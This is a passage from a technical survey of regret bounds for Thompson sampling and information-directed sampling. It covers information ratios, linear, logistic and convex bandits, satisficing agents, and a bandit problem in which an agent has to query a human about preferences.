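The rewriting is an identity, so it gives no regret bound until we bound $\Gamma_t$, but it separates a problem about a whole run into two easier ones. The first is to bound the ratio, which involves only a single posterior and a single round. The proof of the $K/2$ bound makes no argument about how beliefs concentrate, how often the agent has pulled each arm or how many rounds remain. The second is to bound the total information, which cannot exceed a limit set by the prior, whatever algorithm the agent uses. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly a "cost-per-bit" and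 the entropy as the initial uncertainty. Regret is large only if the ratio or the initial uncertainty is large. The ratio can be infinite, as it was for the greedy agent.

The separation is clearest before the Cauchy–Schwarz step. Since $\Delta_t^2 = \Gamma_t\, g_t$, Thompson sampling's total squared regret satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Delta_t^2 \;\le\; \frac{K}{2}\,\mathrm{Ent}(A^*),$$

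with no horizon in it. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, derive a version of this for a wider class of reward distributions and make it the centre of their account. For ten arms and a uniform prior over the best one, the budget is 11.5. An agent that runs for ever can therefore expect at most 1,151 rounds in which its expected regret is 0.1 or more. With probability 0.9 on one arm, the limit is 272 rounds. The $\sqrt{T}$ in the regret bound comes from spending this budget in the most damaging way, in equal amounts: a regret of 0.034 in each of 10,000 rounds uses up 11.5 and adds up to 339.

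Qu and colleagues then take total squared regret over an infinite horizon as the objective to minimise. The best action then doesn't depend on how many rounds remain, which complicates planning when minimising ordinary regret over a finite horizon. A single equation therefore characterises the best policy for every belief. They also explain why the exponent should be 2. With a power $p$ in place of the square, the same argument gives regret of order $T^{1-1/p}$. If $p$ is above 2, this grows faster than necessary. If $p$ is below 2, it would grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, which is impossible for the hardest priors, so the total must be infinite for some priors.

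With two arms, Thompson sampling fits into the same framework. Let $x$ be the expected reward in the next round, which the agent can set anywhere between the two posterior means by mixing the arms. Qu and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling chooses the $x$ that minimises

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(\theta_1,\theta_2)] - x\big)^2 + \nu x, \qquad \nu = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_1 - \theta_2,\ \mathrm{sign}(\theta_1 - \theta_2)\big),$$

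with all expectations under the current posterior. The squared term favours the arm that looks better now, and the penalty $\nu x$ pushes towards the other. In the two-armed example $\nu$ is 0.28 and the minimum lies at $x = 0.70 - 0.14 = 0.56$, Thompson sampling's expected reward.

Almost any rule fits this form if $\nu$ is set to twice the rule's expected regret, so the form alone explains less than it seems to. The formula for $\nu$ is more informative because it measures how uncertain the agent is about which arm is better, weighted by how much reward a mistake would lose. The policy that minimises total squared regret has a different penalty, which is positive only when one arm offers more reward and the other offers more progress in learning.

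An arm can have a substantial probability of being the best even when there is no reason to pull it. Suppose the agent's belief about arm 1 is normal with mean 1 and variance 100, and its belief about arm 2 is normal with mean $-1$ and variance 0.01. Arm 1 has the higher expected reward and nearly all the remaining uncertainty, so there is no reason to pull arm 2. Thompson sampling still pulls it 42% of the time, because that is the probability that arm 2 is better.

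In simulations with two Bernoulli arms and uniform priors, the policy that minimises squared regret had about 30% less cumulative regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. One step of policy improvement, which optimises only the current choice and assumes Thompson sampling from the next round onwards, closed about 90% of that gap. Cruder repairs, such as multiplying $\nu$ by a constant, are risky. Qu and colleagues show that for every constant other than 1, there is a prior under which the resulting rule commits permanently to one arm while the other may be better.

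With more than two arms, Thompson sampling gives some probability to every arm that might be best, whereas the policy that minimises squared regret never needs to mix more than two arms in a round. Qu and colleagues computed that policy only approximately, for small Bernoulli problems and short runs, and it minimises the constant in a regret bound, not regret itself. The bounds show that Thompson sampling's regret grows at the right rate, but these experiments suggest that it could still be reduced by a sizeable constant factor.

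## Related actions: when one choice teaches about others

When a website chooses among 1,000 ads, their click rates are usually related. If an ad for running shoes does well, an ad for sports socks probably will too. Thompson sampling uses these connections without modification, because a click on one ad updates the posterior for every related ad. But the bound of $K/2$ on its information ratio does not depend on them, so it is very loose when a few underlying facts determine the rewards of many arms.

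### Full feedback

Suppose the agent learns after each round what every arm would have paid. An investor who buys one stock a day is in roughly this position, since the prices of the others are public. Let $Z$ be the full set of rewards in a round. The agent observes $Z$ whichever arm it pulls, so its information gain is

$$g = \sum_a p_a D_a, \qquad D_a = D\big(P(Z \mid A^* = a)\,\big\|\,P(Z)\big).$$

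Russo and Van Roy start from the same expression for regret as before and again apply Pinsker's inequality to each term:

$$\Delta = \sum_a p_a(\mu_{a|a} - \mu_a) \;\le\; \sum_a p_a\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_a} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_a p_a D_a} = \sqrt{g/2}.$$

The second inequality holds because an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. Squaring gives $\Gamma \le 1/2$ for any number of arms. The earlier proof had a factor of $K$ because the agent learned about arm $a$ only when it pulled arm $a$.

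In the two-armed example, seeing both rewards raises the information gain from 0.043 to 0.103 nats. The expected regret in the round is still 0.14, so the information ratio falls from 0.46 to 0.19.

The regret bound becomes $\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Ent}(A^*)\,T}$, which depends on the number of arms $K$ only through the entropy, and the entropy is at most $\ln K$. Russo and Van Roy cite a 2007 result by Dani, Hayes and Kakade that for some problems of this kind every algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, so no better rate is possible in general.

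### Linear bandits and the rank argument

Most applications lie between full feedback and independent arms. In a linear bandit, each arm is a known list of $d$ features, $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$, and the unknown $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights. The mean reward is $a\cdot\theta = a_1\theta_1 + \dots + a_d\theta_d$. For an ad, the features might describe its price, format and subject, and the weights would describe how visitors respond to each. If the prior over the weights and the noise in the rewards are both normal, the posterior is also normal, so the agent only needs to track its mean and covariance.

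Russo and Van Roy bound the ratio by arranging the differences of means in a $K \times K$ matrix:

$$M_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i p_j}\,\big(\mu_{i|j} - \mu_i\big).$$

Entry $(i,j)$ measures how far the expected reward of arm $i$ would move if the agent learned that arm $j$ is best. Both parts of the information ratio are related to this matrix. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is $\sum_i p_i(\mu_{i|i} - \mu_i)$, which is the expected regret $\Delta$. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of its squared entries is at most $g/2$.

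A standard inequality connects the two sums. For a matrix of rank $r$ (one with $r$ linearly independent rows),

$$(\mathrm{trace}\,M)^2 \le r\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2.$$

The $r \times r$ identity matrix gives equality, since its trace is $r$ and its squared entries sum to $r$. Any $K \times K$ matrix has rank at most $K$, so the inequality gives the general bound $\Delta^2 \le \tfrac{K}{2}\,g$ again. In a linear bandit the rank is much smaller. Let $m$ be the posterior mean of the weights and $m_j$ their mean given that arm $j$ is best. Then $\mu_{i|j} - \mu_i = a_i\cdot(m_j - m)$, so $M$ is the product of a $K \times d$ matrix built from the features and a $d \times K$ matrix built from the shifts in the weights. A product of this shape has rank at most $d$. Hence

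$$\Gamma \le \frac{d}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, d\;\mathrm{Ent}(A^*)\,T}.$$

For 1,000 arms with 5 features, the information ratio bounds $K/2$ and $d/2$ are 500 and 2.5. If every arm is equally likely to be best, the entropy is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.91$ nats. Over 10,000 rounds, the general regret bound is 5,877, or 0.59 per round, which is a weak guarantee because regret in a single round cannot exceed 1. The linear bound is 416, or 0.042 per round. With full feedback, the bound would fall to 186.

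Richer observations can reduce the ratio below $d/2$. Suppose an agent funds $m$ of $d$ projects in each round and its reward is their average return. If it sees only the average, the problem is a linear bandit and the ratio is at most $d/2$. If it sees each funded project's return, and the returns are independent given the history, Russo and Van Roy prove that the ratio is at most $d/(2m^2)$. When the agent funds 5 projects out of 20, it has 15,504 possible choices, and seeing the individual returns lowers the bound from 10 to 0.4.

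### When the best action is too much to learn

The linear bound still contains the entropy of the best arm. If $n$ arms are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere and the prior favours no direction, this entropy is $\ln n$. Doubling the number of arms raises it by 0.69 nats, even though each new arm is almost a copy of an old one and choosing the wrong one of the pair causes almost no regret. With a continuum of arms, the entropy is infinite, so the bound is useless.

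Russo and Van Roy dealt with this by analysing a variant of Thompson sampling that chooses only from a fine grid of arms. This variant has regret of order $d\sqrt{T\ln T}$ when the arms and weights are bounded. They stated without proof that a similar result holds when the agent samples from all the arms.

Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, proved such a bound for Thompson sampling itself. They divide the possible environments into cells. Two environments may share a cell only if an agent that takes the best action for one when the other is true loses at most $\varepsilon$ per round. Let $\psi$ be the cell that contains the true environment. An agent that knew $\psi$ could pick any environment in the cell, take the best action for it, and lose at most $\varepsilon$ per round. Learning $\psi$ can take far less information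 than learning $\theta$ or $A^*$ exactly.

The difficulty is that Thompson sampling aims at the exact optimum, not at $\psi$. Dong and Van Roy handle this by comparing Thompson sampling, one round at a time, with an imaginary "compressed" version:

1. In each cell, replace the environments that Thompson sampling might draw with a random mix of at most two of them. Choose the mix so that its actions earn no more on average than those of Thompson sampling's draws from that cell, and reveal no more about $\psi$.
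2. Compare two independent draws from the compressed version, one from the true cell, as a benchmark, and one from a cell drawn from the posterior, as the agent's choice. The benchmark is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, and the choice earns no more than Thompson sampling does. Thompson sampling's regret is therefore at most the gap between the two draws plus $\varepsilon$.
3. Bound the squared gap by a ratio $\tilde\Gamma$ times the information that the compressed choice yields about the benchmark. This is no more than the information that Thompson sampling gains about $\psi$.

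A suitable mix always exists. Each environment in a cell corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the expected reward of its best action and the information that action yields about $\psi$. The average of these points lies inside the polygon they span. Moving from the average towards lower reward and lower information eventually reaches an edge, and any point on an edge is a mix of two corners.

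Summing over rounds as in the original proof gives

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\tilde\Gamma\;\mathrm{Ent}(\psi)\,T} + \varepsilon T.$$

The analyst can choose $\varepsilon$ freely, because the agent never uses it. The same tradeoff is the subject of rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory behind lossy compression. This theory characterizes the least information needed to describe something to within a given error. Here the error is the reward lost per round, and the least information needed for a description with error at most $\varepsilon$ can replace $\mathrm{Ent}(\psi)$ in the bound.

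In a linear bandit the rank argument applies to the compressed version too, so $\tilde\Gamma \le d/2$. If arms and weights lie in a ball of radius 1 and the mean reward is $\tfrac12 a\cdot\theta$, then $(1 + 2/\varepsilon)^d$ cells are enough. (Dong and Van Roy print $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $2/\varepsilon$, apparently confusing a radius with a diameter. The slip affects only a constant inside a logarithm.) For $d = 5$ and $T = 10{,}000$ the two parts of the bound are:

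| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Cost of learning the cell | Loss within the cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 617 | 1,000 | 1,617 |
| 0.01 | 814 | 100 | 914 |
| 0.001 | 975 | 10 | 985 |

None of these totals depends on the number of arms. With 1,000 arms, the entropy bound of 416 is better, and it stays better up to about $3 \times 10^{14}$ arms. Dong and Van Roy's result therefore matters mainly for continuous action sets, where the entropy bound is infinite.

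Setting $\varepsilon = d/\sqrt{2T}$ gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T\ln T}$. The known lower bound for worst-case regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, so the result is within a factor of $\sqrt{\ln T}$ of the best possible rate.

### Settling for a good enough action

Dong and Van Roy use the coarse target only in their proof, and the agent still tries to find the exact optimum. Seeking the exact optimum can be a mistake when time is short. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* gives an extreme case with infinitely many arms, each paying a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. There is no noise, so one pull reveals an arm's reward exactly. Thompson sampling still never pulls the same arm twice, because there is always a better arm among the infinitely many untried ones. Its average loss stays at 0.5 per round, even after it finds an arm that pays 0.99.

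The paper's alternative, satisficing Thompson sampling, adds a check to the usual rule:

1. Draw an environment from the posterior and find its best arm.
2. Look through the arms already tried, in order, for one that is within $\varepsilon$ of that best arm in the sampled environment.
3. Pull the first such arm. If there is none, pull the best arm as usual.

In the infinite example, the satisficing agent tries new arms until one gives a reward of at least $1 - \varepsilon$, then stays with it. The paper measures performance by discounted regret, which weights the loss in round $t$ (counting from 0) by $\gamma^t$. This is equivalent to ordinary regret when the process has probability $1 - \gamma$ of ending after each round. Thompson sampling has discounted regret of $\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}$, while the satisficing agent with $\varepsilon = \sqrt{1-\gamma}$ has at most $\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}$.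 For $\gamma = 0.99$, an expected run of 100 rounds, the discounted regret is 50 for Thompson sampling and about 9.1 for the satisficing agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The general theorem again has two terms. Let $\tilde A$ be any target action, such as the first one within $\varepsilon$ of optimal that the agent happens to try. Discounted regret is at most

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(A^*) - r_\theta(\tilde A)\big]}{1-\gamma} + \sqrt{\frac{\Gamma\;\mathrm{Ent}(\tilde A)}{1-\gamma^2}},$$

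where $\Gamma$ is a discounted average of the information ratios for learning $\tilde A$, and the entropy is conditional on the agent's private randomness. The first term is the cost of settling for $\tilde A$ and the second is the cost of finding it. When observations are noisy and a fraction $\delta$ of arms are good enough, the target's entropy is at most $1 + \ln(1/\delta)$, although the entropy of the best arm is infinite.

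The paper also reports simulations on four problems with 250 arms each, including one with linear rewards. In all four, the satisficing version's regret per round fell faster in the early rounds. The problems were chosen to favour it, since near-optimal arms were much easier to find than the best one. A fixed tolerance can also lead to regret that never stops accumulating. In the noiseless problem, Thompson sampling eventually finds the best arm and then has no further regret, whereas an agent with a tolerance of 0.05 may settle permanently on an arm up to 0.05 worse.

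### Logistic rewards

A linear model is a poor fit for clicks, because it can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. The logistic bandit passes $a\cdot\theta$ through an S-shaped curve, so that the probability of a reward is

$$\frac{e^{\beta\, a\cdot\theta}}{1 + e^{\beta\, a\cdot\theta}}.$$

The slope $\beta$ sets how sharply the probability of success rises with $a\cdot\theta$. When $\beta$ is very large, an arm succeeds almost always or almost never, depending on the sign of $a\cdot\theta$. Good and bad arms should then be easy to tell apart, yet most earlier regret bounds grew as $e^\beta$.

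Dong and Van Roy conjectured that the ratio for compressed Thompson sampling stays below $d/2$ for every $\beta$, but supported this only with calculations on randomly generated problems. In 2019 Dong, Ma and Van Roy proved a bound on the ordinary ratio for $\beta$ below 2 and derived a regret bound from it. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* that this regret bound does not follow, because the derivation uses the ordinary ratio in a theorem that requires the compressed one.

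Gouverneur and colleagues avoid compressed sampling altogether. They replace $\theta$ with the nearest point $\theta_\varepsilon$ on a grid of spacing $\varepsilon$, and show that this changes the information gained in a round by at most $\beta\varepsilon$. The approximation error therefore enters as information, where Dong and Van Roy count it as lost reward:

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{\Gamma\, T\,\big(\mathrm{Ent}(\theta_\varepsilon) + \beta\varepsilon T\big)}.$$

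This needs only a bound on the ordinary ratio, and they prove that $\Gamma \le \tfrac92\, d/\alpha^2$ for every $\beta$. Here $\alpha$ measures how well the available arms match the possible weight vectors. Each weight vector $\theta$ has a largest value of $a\cdot\theta$ over the arms $a$, and $\alpha$ is the smallest of these largest values. It equals 1 if every weight vector has length 1 and is itself available as an arm.

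The resulting regret is of order $(d/\alpha)\sqrt{T\ln(\beta T/d)}$. With $d = 5$, $T = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 1$, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 10 increases the bound from about 3,250 to 3,630, while a factor of $e^\beta$ would grow about 8,100-fold. The guarantee weakens when the arms match the weights badly. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound is ten times larger and exceeds 10,000, the most the agent could lose. Some dependence on $\beta$ is unavoidable. Dong, Ma and Van Roy showed that no algorithm has a regret bound of the form $p(d)\,T^{1-\epsilon}$, with $p$ a polynomial and $\epsilon > 0$ fixed, that holds for all logistic bandits with a given $\alpha$ regardless of $\beta$.

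### Convex losses, where Thompson sampling can fail

In convex bandit problems, the agent chooses a point $x$ in a $d$-dimensional region and suffers a loss $f(x)$, where $f$ is an unknown convex function, shaped like a bowl or a valley. Thompson sampling draws a loss function from the posterior and plays its lowest point. Convexity makes a known function easy to minimise, but it does not guarantee that the agent can learn an unknown one efficiently.

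Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2025) showed that Thompson sampling can fail catastrophically on general convex losses in many dimensions, as Li (2026) reports in *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits*. They also found that it succeeds on a class of ridge functions, which vary in only one direction: $f(x) = \ell(x\cdot\theta)$, where both the direction $\theta$ and the curve $\ell$ are unknown. If $\ell$ is convex and never decreases, Bayesian regret is of order $d^{5/2}\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. Bakhtiari and colleagues guessed that $\ell$ could be allowed to decrease but could not prove it.

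Li, in a preprint of September 2026, proves that Thompson sampling has regret of order $d^{9/2}\sqrt{T}$, again up to logarithms, for convex ridge losses whose curve may fall and then rise. The main obstacle is a set of candidate losses in which playing the lowest point of one candidate does not help the agent tell whether another is true. With a large set of this kind, the agent could keep incurring regret while learning little. Li shows that such a set has at most $3(d+1)^2 - (d+1) - 1$ members (101 in five dimensions) and constructs sets with $d(d+1)$ members (30 in five dimensions). The upper limit leads to a bound of order $d^8$ on the information ratio. The square root of this bound contributes $d^4$ to the regret, and the information needed to identify the loss approximately contributes the remaining $\sqrt d$.

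The explicit constant in Li's bound is so large that, even in two dimensions on a region of diameter 1, the bound drops below the trivial limit of one unit of loss per round only after about $4 \times 10^{17}$ rounds. The theorem shows that regret grows polynomially with dimension, but it gives no useful guarantee for a run of realistic length. Whether the $d^{5/2}$ rate holds without the second condition is still open. A different algorithm, due to Lattimore, has worst-case regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms on ridge losses, even when the curve changes from round to round. The higher powers of $d$ therefore come from Thompson sampling or its analysis rather than the difficulty of the problem.

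## Queries worth making but never optimal: information-directed sampling

Thompson sampling takes only actions that are best under some hypothesis the agent still considers possible. In the two-armed example this was harmless, because pulling an arm was the only way to learn about it. In other problems, the agent already knows that the most informative action, such as a diagnostic test or a question to a supervisor, is suboptimal. Thompson sampling gives such an action probability zero, however much it would reveal.

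### A revealing action

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give a contrived example. One of $K$ arms gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An additional action, action 0, gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good arm. This reward is never more than a half, so action 0 is never the best action. But the reward is different for every $\theta$, so taking action 0 once identifies the good arm.

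Thompson sampling never chooses action 0 and tries the arms one at a time, eliminating one with each failure. With $K = 100$, it makes 49.5 wrong pulls on average, each with a regret of 1. An agent that starts with action 0 has a regret of about 0.97 in the first round and none afterwards. Upper confidence bound algorithms fail in the same way, because the highest plausible reward of action 0 is always below that of some arm.

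With four or more arms, action 0 in this example also has the highest expected reward in the first round (0.026 against 0.010 when $K = 100$), so even a greedy agent would take it. Dividing its reward by 100 removes this problem. Action 0 then has the lowest expected immediate reward, but taking it still reduces regret by more than 48 units over a long run.

Another of Russo and Van Roy's examples is closer to practice. One of 1,024 features carries all the reward. The agent can test any set of $n$ features, and earns $1/n$ if the set contains the right one and nothing otherwise. Every set drawn from the remaining candidates has the same expected reward, so the agent sacrifices no immediate reward by testing half of them at once. Ten such tests find the feature with a total regret of 9.0. Thompson sampling tests one feature at a time, because the best action in any known environment is to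 test a single feature, and its expected regret is 511.5.

### Minimising the ratio directly

Russo and Van Roy's remedy is to use the information ratio to choose actions as well as to analyse them. Let $\Delta_t(a)$ be the expected regret of action $a$ and $g_t(a)$ the information about $A^*$ that the agent expects from observing its result. Information-directed sampling (IDS) draws its action from the distribution

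$$\pi_t \in \arg\min_{\pi}\ \frac{\big(\sum_a \pi(a)\,\Delta_t(a)\big)^2}{\sum_a \pi(a)\,g_t(a)}.$$

For the same beliefs, the information ratio of IDS is never larger than that of Thompson sampling, so the limits of $K/2$, $d/2$ and $1/2$ also apply to IDS. The corresponding regret bounds apply too, because the general information-ratio bound holds for any algorithm. In the example with 1,024 features, the first-round ratio is 129 for Thompson sampling and 1.4 for IDS.

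The minimisation is easier than it looks, because the objective is convex. Take two action distributions with expected regrets $x_1, x_2$ and information gains $y_1, y_2$, and mix them with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

$$\frac{(\lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2)^2}{\lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2} \;\le\; \lambda\,\frac{x_1^2}{y_1} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{x_2^2}{y_2}.$$

A mixture's ratio is therefore never above the average of the two ratios, and a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

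IDS also never needs to mix more than two actions, for the same geometric reason as in Dong and Van Roy's compressed sampling. Here the corners of the polygon are actions, plotted by expected regret and information gain. Since lower regret and higher information both reduce the ratio, some best mixture lies on an edge. It is therefore enough to check every pair of actions. If action 2 has higher regret and higher information than action 1, the best probability for action 2 is

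$$q = \frac{\Delta(1)}{\Delta(2)-\Delta(1)} - \frac{2g(1)}{g(2)-g(1)},$$

replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it exceeds 1.

Suppose the agent in the two-armed example can also use a round to run a test that gives no reward but reveals which arm is better. The test has an expected regret of 0.70, the full value of the better arm, and an information gain of 0.673 nats, all of the agent's uncertainty about $A^*$.

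| Choice | Expected regret | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.72 |
| Arm 2 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.46 |
| Test | 0.70 | 0.673 | 0.73 |
| Thompson sampling (arm 2 with probability 0.40) | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.46 |
| Best mix of the two arms (arm 2 with probability 0.62) | 0.16 | 0.059 | 0.45 |
| Best mix of arm 1 and the test (test with probability 0.12) | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.32 |

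IDS runs the test about one time in eight and otherwise pulls arm 1. It stops pulling arm 2 because the test provides information with less regret. At an expected regret of 0.20, arm 2 yields 0.086 nats, while a mix of arm 1 and the test yields 0.124. Without the test, IDS would have been barely better than Thompson sampling.

IDS does not account for how many rounds remain, so it runs the test with the same probability whether ten rounds are left or two. With ten left, running the test immediately and then pulling the better arm yields 6.3 in expectation, slightly more than the 6.2 from trying arm 2 once. With two left, running the test first yields 0.70, compared with 1.20 for skipping the test and pulling only arms.

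A rule that depends only on current beliefs needs some randomisation. Suppose arm 1 is known to succeed half the time, and arm 2 succeeds either three quarters or one quarter of the time. If a deterministic rule picks arm 1 at some belief, the result gives no new information, so the belief doesn't change and the rule picks arm 1 forever. A rule that never picks arm 1 keeps picking arm 2 even when arm 2 is worse. Russo and Van Roy conclude that every such deterministic rule has regret proportional to $T$ for some prior.

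### The price of computing information

IDS also does well on problems where Thompson sampling doesn't rule out useful queries. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations with ten Bernoulli arms and a thousand rounds, its average regret was 18.0, compared with 28.1 for Thompson sampling. With ten normally distributed arms, a variant of IDS averaged 58.4 against Thompson sampling's 69.1, but its bad runs were worse. One run in twenty had regret above 158, compared with 127 for Thompson sampling. Minimising the ratio lowers a bound on average regret but doesn't specifically protect against an unlucky run.

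IDS takes much more computation than Thompson sampling because it integrates over the whole posterior to find each action's expected regret and information gain, instead of drawing from the posterior once. In the Bernoulli experiment, an IDS decision took 0.011 seconds with ten arms and 0.19 seconds with seventy, about 440 and 6,600 times as long as Thompson sampling. Because the computation grows with the square of the number of arms, the same code would take over a minute per decision with the 1,364 ads in the average Yahoo choice set, while visits arrived more than three times a second.

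The agent can replace $g(a)$ with a quantity that is easier to compute, the variance $v(a)$ of $\mathbb{E}[R_a \mid A^*]$, which measures how much the expected reward of action $a$ depends on which action is best. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives $g(a) \ge 2v(a)$, so an action with high $v(a)$ must be informative. Replacing $g$ with $v$ preserves the limits of $K/2$ and $d/2$, and it barely changed average regret in the Bernoulli experiment (18.1). For linear bandits, the agent can estimate $v$ from posterior samples. With 10,000 samples, choosing among 100 arms in 30 dimensions took 0.08 seconds.

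Estimating the regret and information gain weakens the guarantee for IDS. Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi (2026), in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, study actions that intervene on a known network of causes, where data from one intervention inform the agent about others. Their regret bound for IDS has an extra term for the error in these estimates and recovers the usual rate only if the agent knows both quantities exactly.

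### A problem in which the agent must ask

In the examples so far, Thompson sampling was slow but did find the best action. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) describes a "bandit alignment problem" in which it never finds it. Each of $N$ arms has two unknowns, $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$. Arm $a$ produces outcome 1 with probability $\phi_a$ and outcome 0 otherwise. A human's preference $\theta_a$ is the weight he or she gives to outcome 1 on that arm. Under the prior, all the $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$.

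In each round the agent either pulls an arm or asks the human about one. If it pulls arm $a$, it sees the outcome and earns $\theta_a$ for outcome 1 or $1-\theta_a$ for outcome 0, but it never sees what it has earned. If it asks about arm $a$, the human answers 1 with probability $\theta_a$ and 0 otherwise, and the agent's reward is $-1$. The expected reward of pulling arm $a$ is

$$r(a) = \phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a).$$

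An arm that produces outcome 1 nine times in ten is worth 0.74 if $\theta_a = 0.8$ and 0.26 if $\theta_a = 0.2$. The agent cannot determine from the outcomes alone which value of $\theta_a$ is correct.

Thompson sampling never asks. Under every hypothesis each arm has an expected reward of at least 0, while a question has a reward of $-1$, so the best action in the sampled environment is always an arm. The price is irrelevant: a question that cost 0.001 would fare no better. The history therefore contains only outcomes, which depend on $\phi$, and the agent's beliefs about $\theta$ stay at the prior. Since each $\theta_a$ keeps a mean of $\tfrac12$ and stays independent of $\phi_a$, the posterior mean reward of every arm is

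$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_a \mid h_t] + \tfrac12\,\big(1-\mathbb{E}[\phi_a \mid h_t]\big) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever outcomes the agent has seen. With 16 arms the best one is worth 0.80 on average. Thompson sampling earns 0.50, so its regret is about 0.30 per round for ever.

Jeon and Van Roy state that Thompson sampling picks every arm with equal probability in every round. This is true at the start, and throughout if there are only two arms, but with three or more the probabilities can change. Suppose the agent has learned that one arm almost always produces outcome 1 and that two others produce it half the time. Those two arms are worth $\tfrac12$ whatever the human prefers, while the predictable arm could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The predictable arm is the best with probability about a half, so Thompson sampling pulls it about half the time and each of the others about a quarter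 of the time. This change does not reduce regret, because every arm still has the same expected reward, so the conclusion that regret grows in proportion to $T$ still holds.

The $K/2$ limit does not apply here because its proof assumes that the agent observes its rewards. In the bandit alignment problem, pulling an arm reveals the outcome but not the reward, so an agent can keep losing reward after it has nothing left to learn from pulling arms.

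### What IDS has to learn, and how fast

For this problem, Jeon and Van Roy have IDS measure information about all of $(\theta, \phi)$ rather than about which arm is best, because no single observation at the start carries any information about the best arm. If a first pull produces outcome 1, the human is as likely to dislike that outcome as to like it. If a first question gets the answer 1, the arm is as likely to produce outcome 0 as outcome 1. Only a combination of pulls and answers distinguishes good arms from bad.

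That choice affects when the agent asks questions. A first pull and a first question each provide 0.19 nats of information, but with 16 arms the pull has an expected regret of 0.30 and the question 1.80. IDS only pulls arms until further pulls have become much less informative, which takes about 25 pulls per arm, or 400 rounds in all. After that, it mixes in questions.

Jeon and Van Roy bound the regret of IDS by analyzing a simpler rule that the agent does not have to run. Let $|A| = 2N$ be the number of actions, counting both pulls and questions.

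1. Draw an arm as Thompson sampling would. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ pull it, and with probability $\varepsilon$ ask the human about it.
2. Bound this rule's information ratio. The agent now learns about both unknowns for every arm that might be best, and the questions add at most $2\varepsilon$ to its expected regret. For $\varepsilon \le \tfrac12$, the ratios over $T$ rounds sum to at most $|A|T/\varepsilon + 32\varepsilon^2T^2$. IDS minimises the ratio after every history, so its own ratios obey the same limit.
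3. Bound the total information. The entropy of $(\theta,\phi)$ is infinite, because its components are continuous, but $T$ observations can reveal at most $|A|\ln(4T)$ nats about it.
4. Multiply the two limits and take the square root. With $\varepsilon = \sqrt{|A|/T}$, the result is

$$\mathrm{BR}_T \le \sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;|A|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}.$$

The bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average regret per round goes to zero. But the bound is too loose to be useful for runs of realistic length. Regret in a round cannot exceed 2, the difference between a reward of 1 and the reward of −1 for asking a question. With 16 arms, and so 32 actions, the bound falls below 2 per round only after about 1.1 billion rounds, and below Thompson sampling's regret of 0.30 per round only after about four trillion.

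The bound is weak partly because of the choice of $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = (|A|/T)^{1/3}$ balances the two terms in step 2 and gives a bound of $\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\,|A|^{5/6}\,T^{2/3}$, which drops below 2 per round after about ten million rounds. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true rate is $\sqrt{|A|T}$.

If the conjecture is right, it must depend on the uniform prior. Suppose the two best arms differ in value by $\delta$ because the human's preferences differ slightly. Telling them apart takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ questions, each with regret above 1, while failing to tell them apart can add regret of about $\delta$ in every round. When $\delta = T^{-1/3}$, the total regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ either way. No algorithm can improve on this order for a prior that concentrates on such near-ties, but near-ties are rare under the uniform prior.

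Regret of order $T^{2/3}$ is typical when an agent must take suboptimal actions just to gain information, and IDS can achieve this rate without any change to its objective. Bounds of this order come from cubing the regret in the information ratio instead of squaring it. Lattimore and György proved in 2021 that the distribution that minimizes the ratio with squared regret also brings the ratio with cubed regret within a factor of 2 of its minimum.

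This matters in sparse linear bandits, where only $s$ of $d$ features affect the reward. Up to constants and logarithms, the achievable regret rate is $\sqrt{sdT}$ when data are plentiful and $(sT)^{2/3}$ when they are scarce, and most algorithms suit only one of these cases. With 5 relevant features out of 10,000 and 100,000 rounds, the first expression is about 71,000 and the second about 6,300. Hao and colleagues showed in 2021 that IDS achieves the better rate in both cases on average over a prior. *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (Schwartz, Flynn and Neu, 2025) proves the same rates for every fixed environment, using an "optimistic" version of IDS.

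### The simulation

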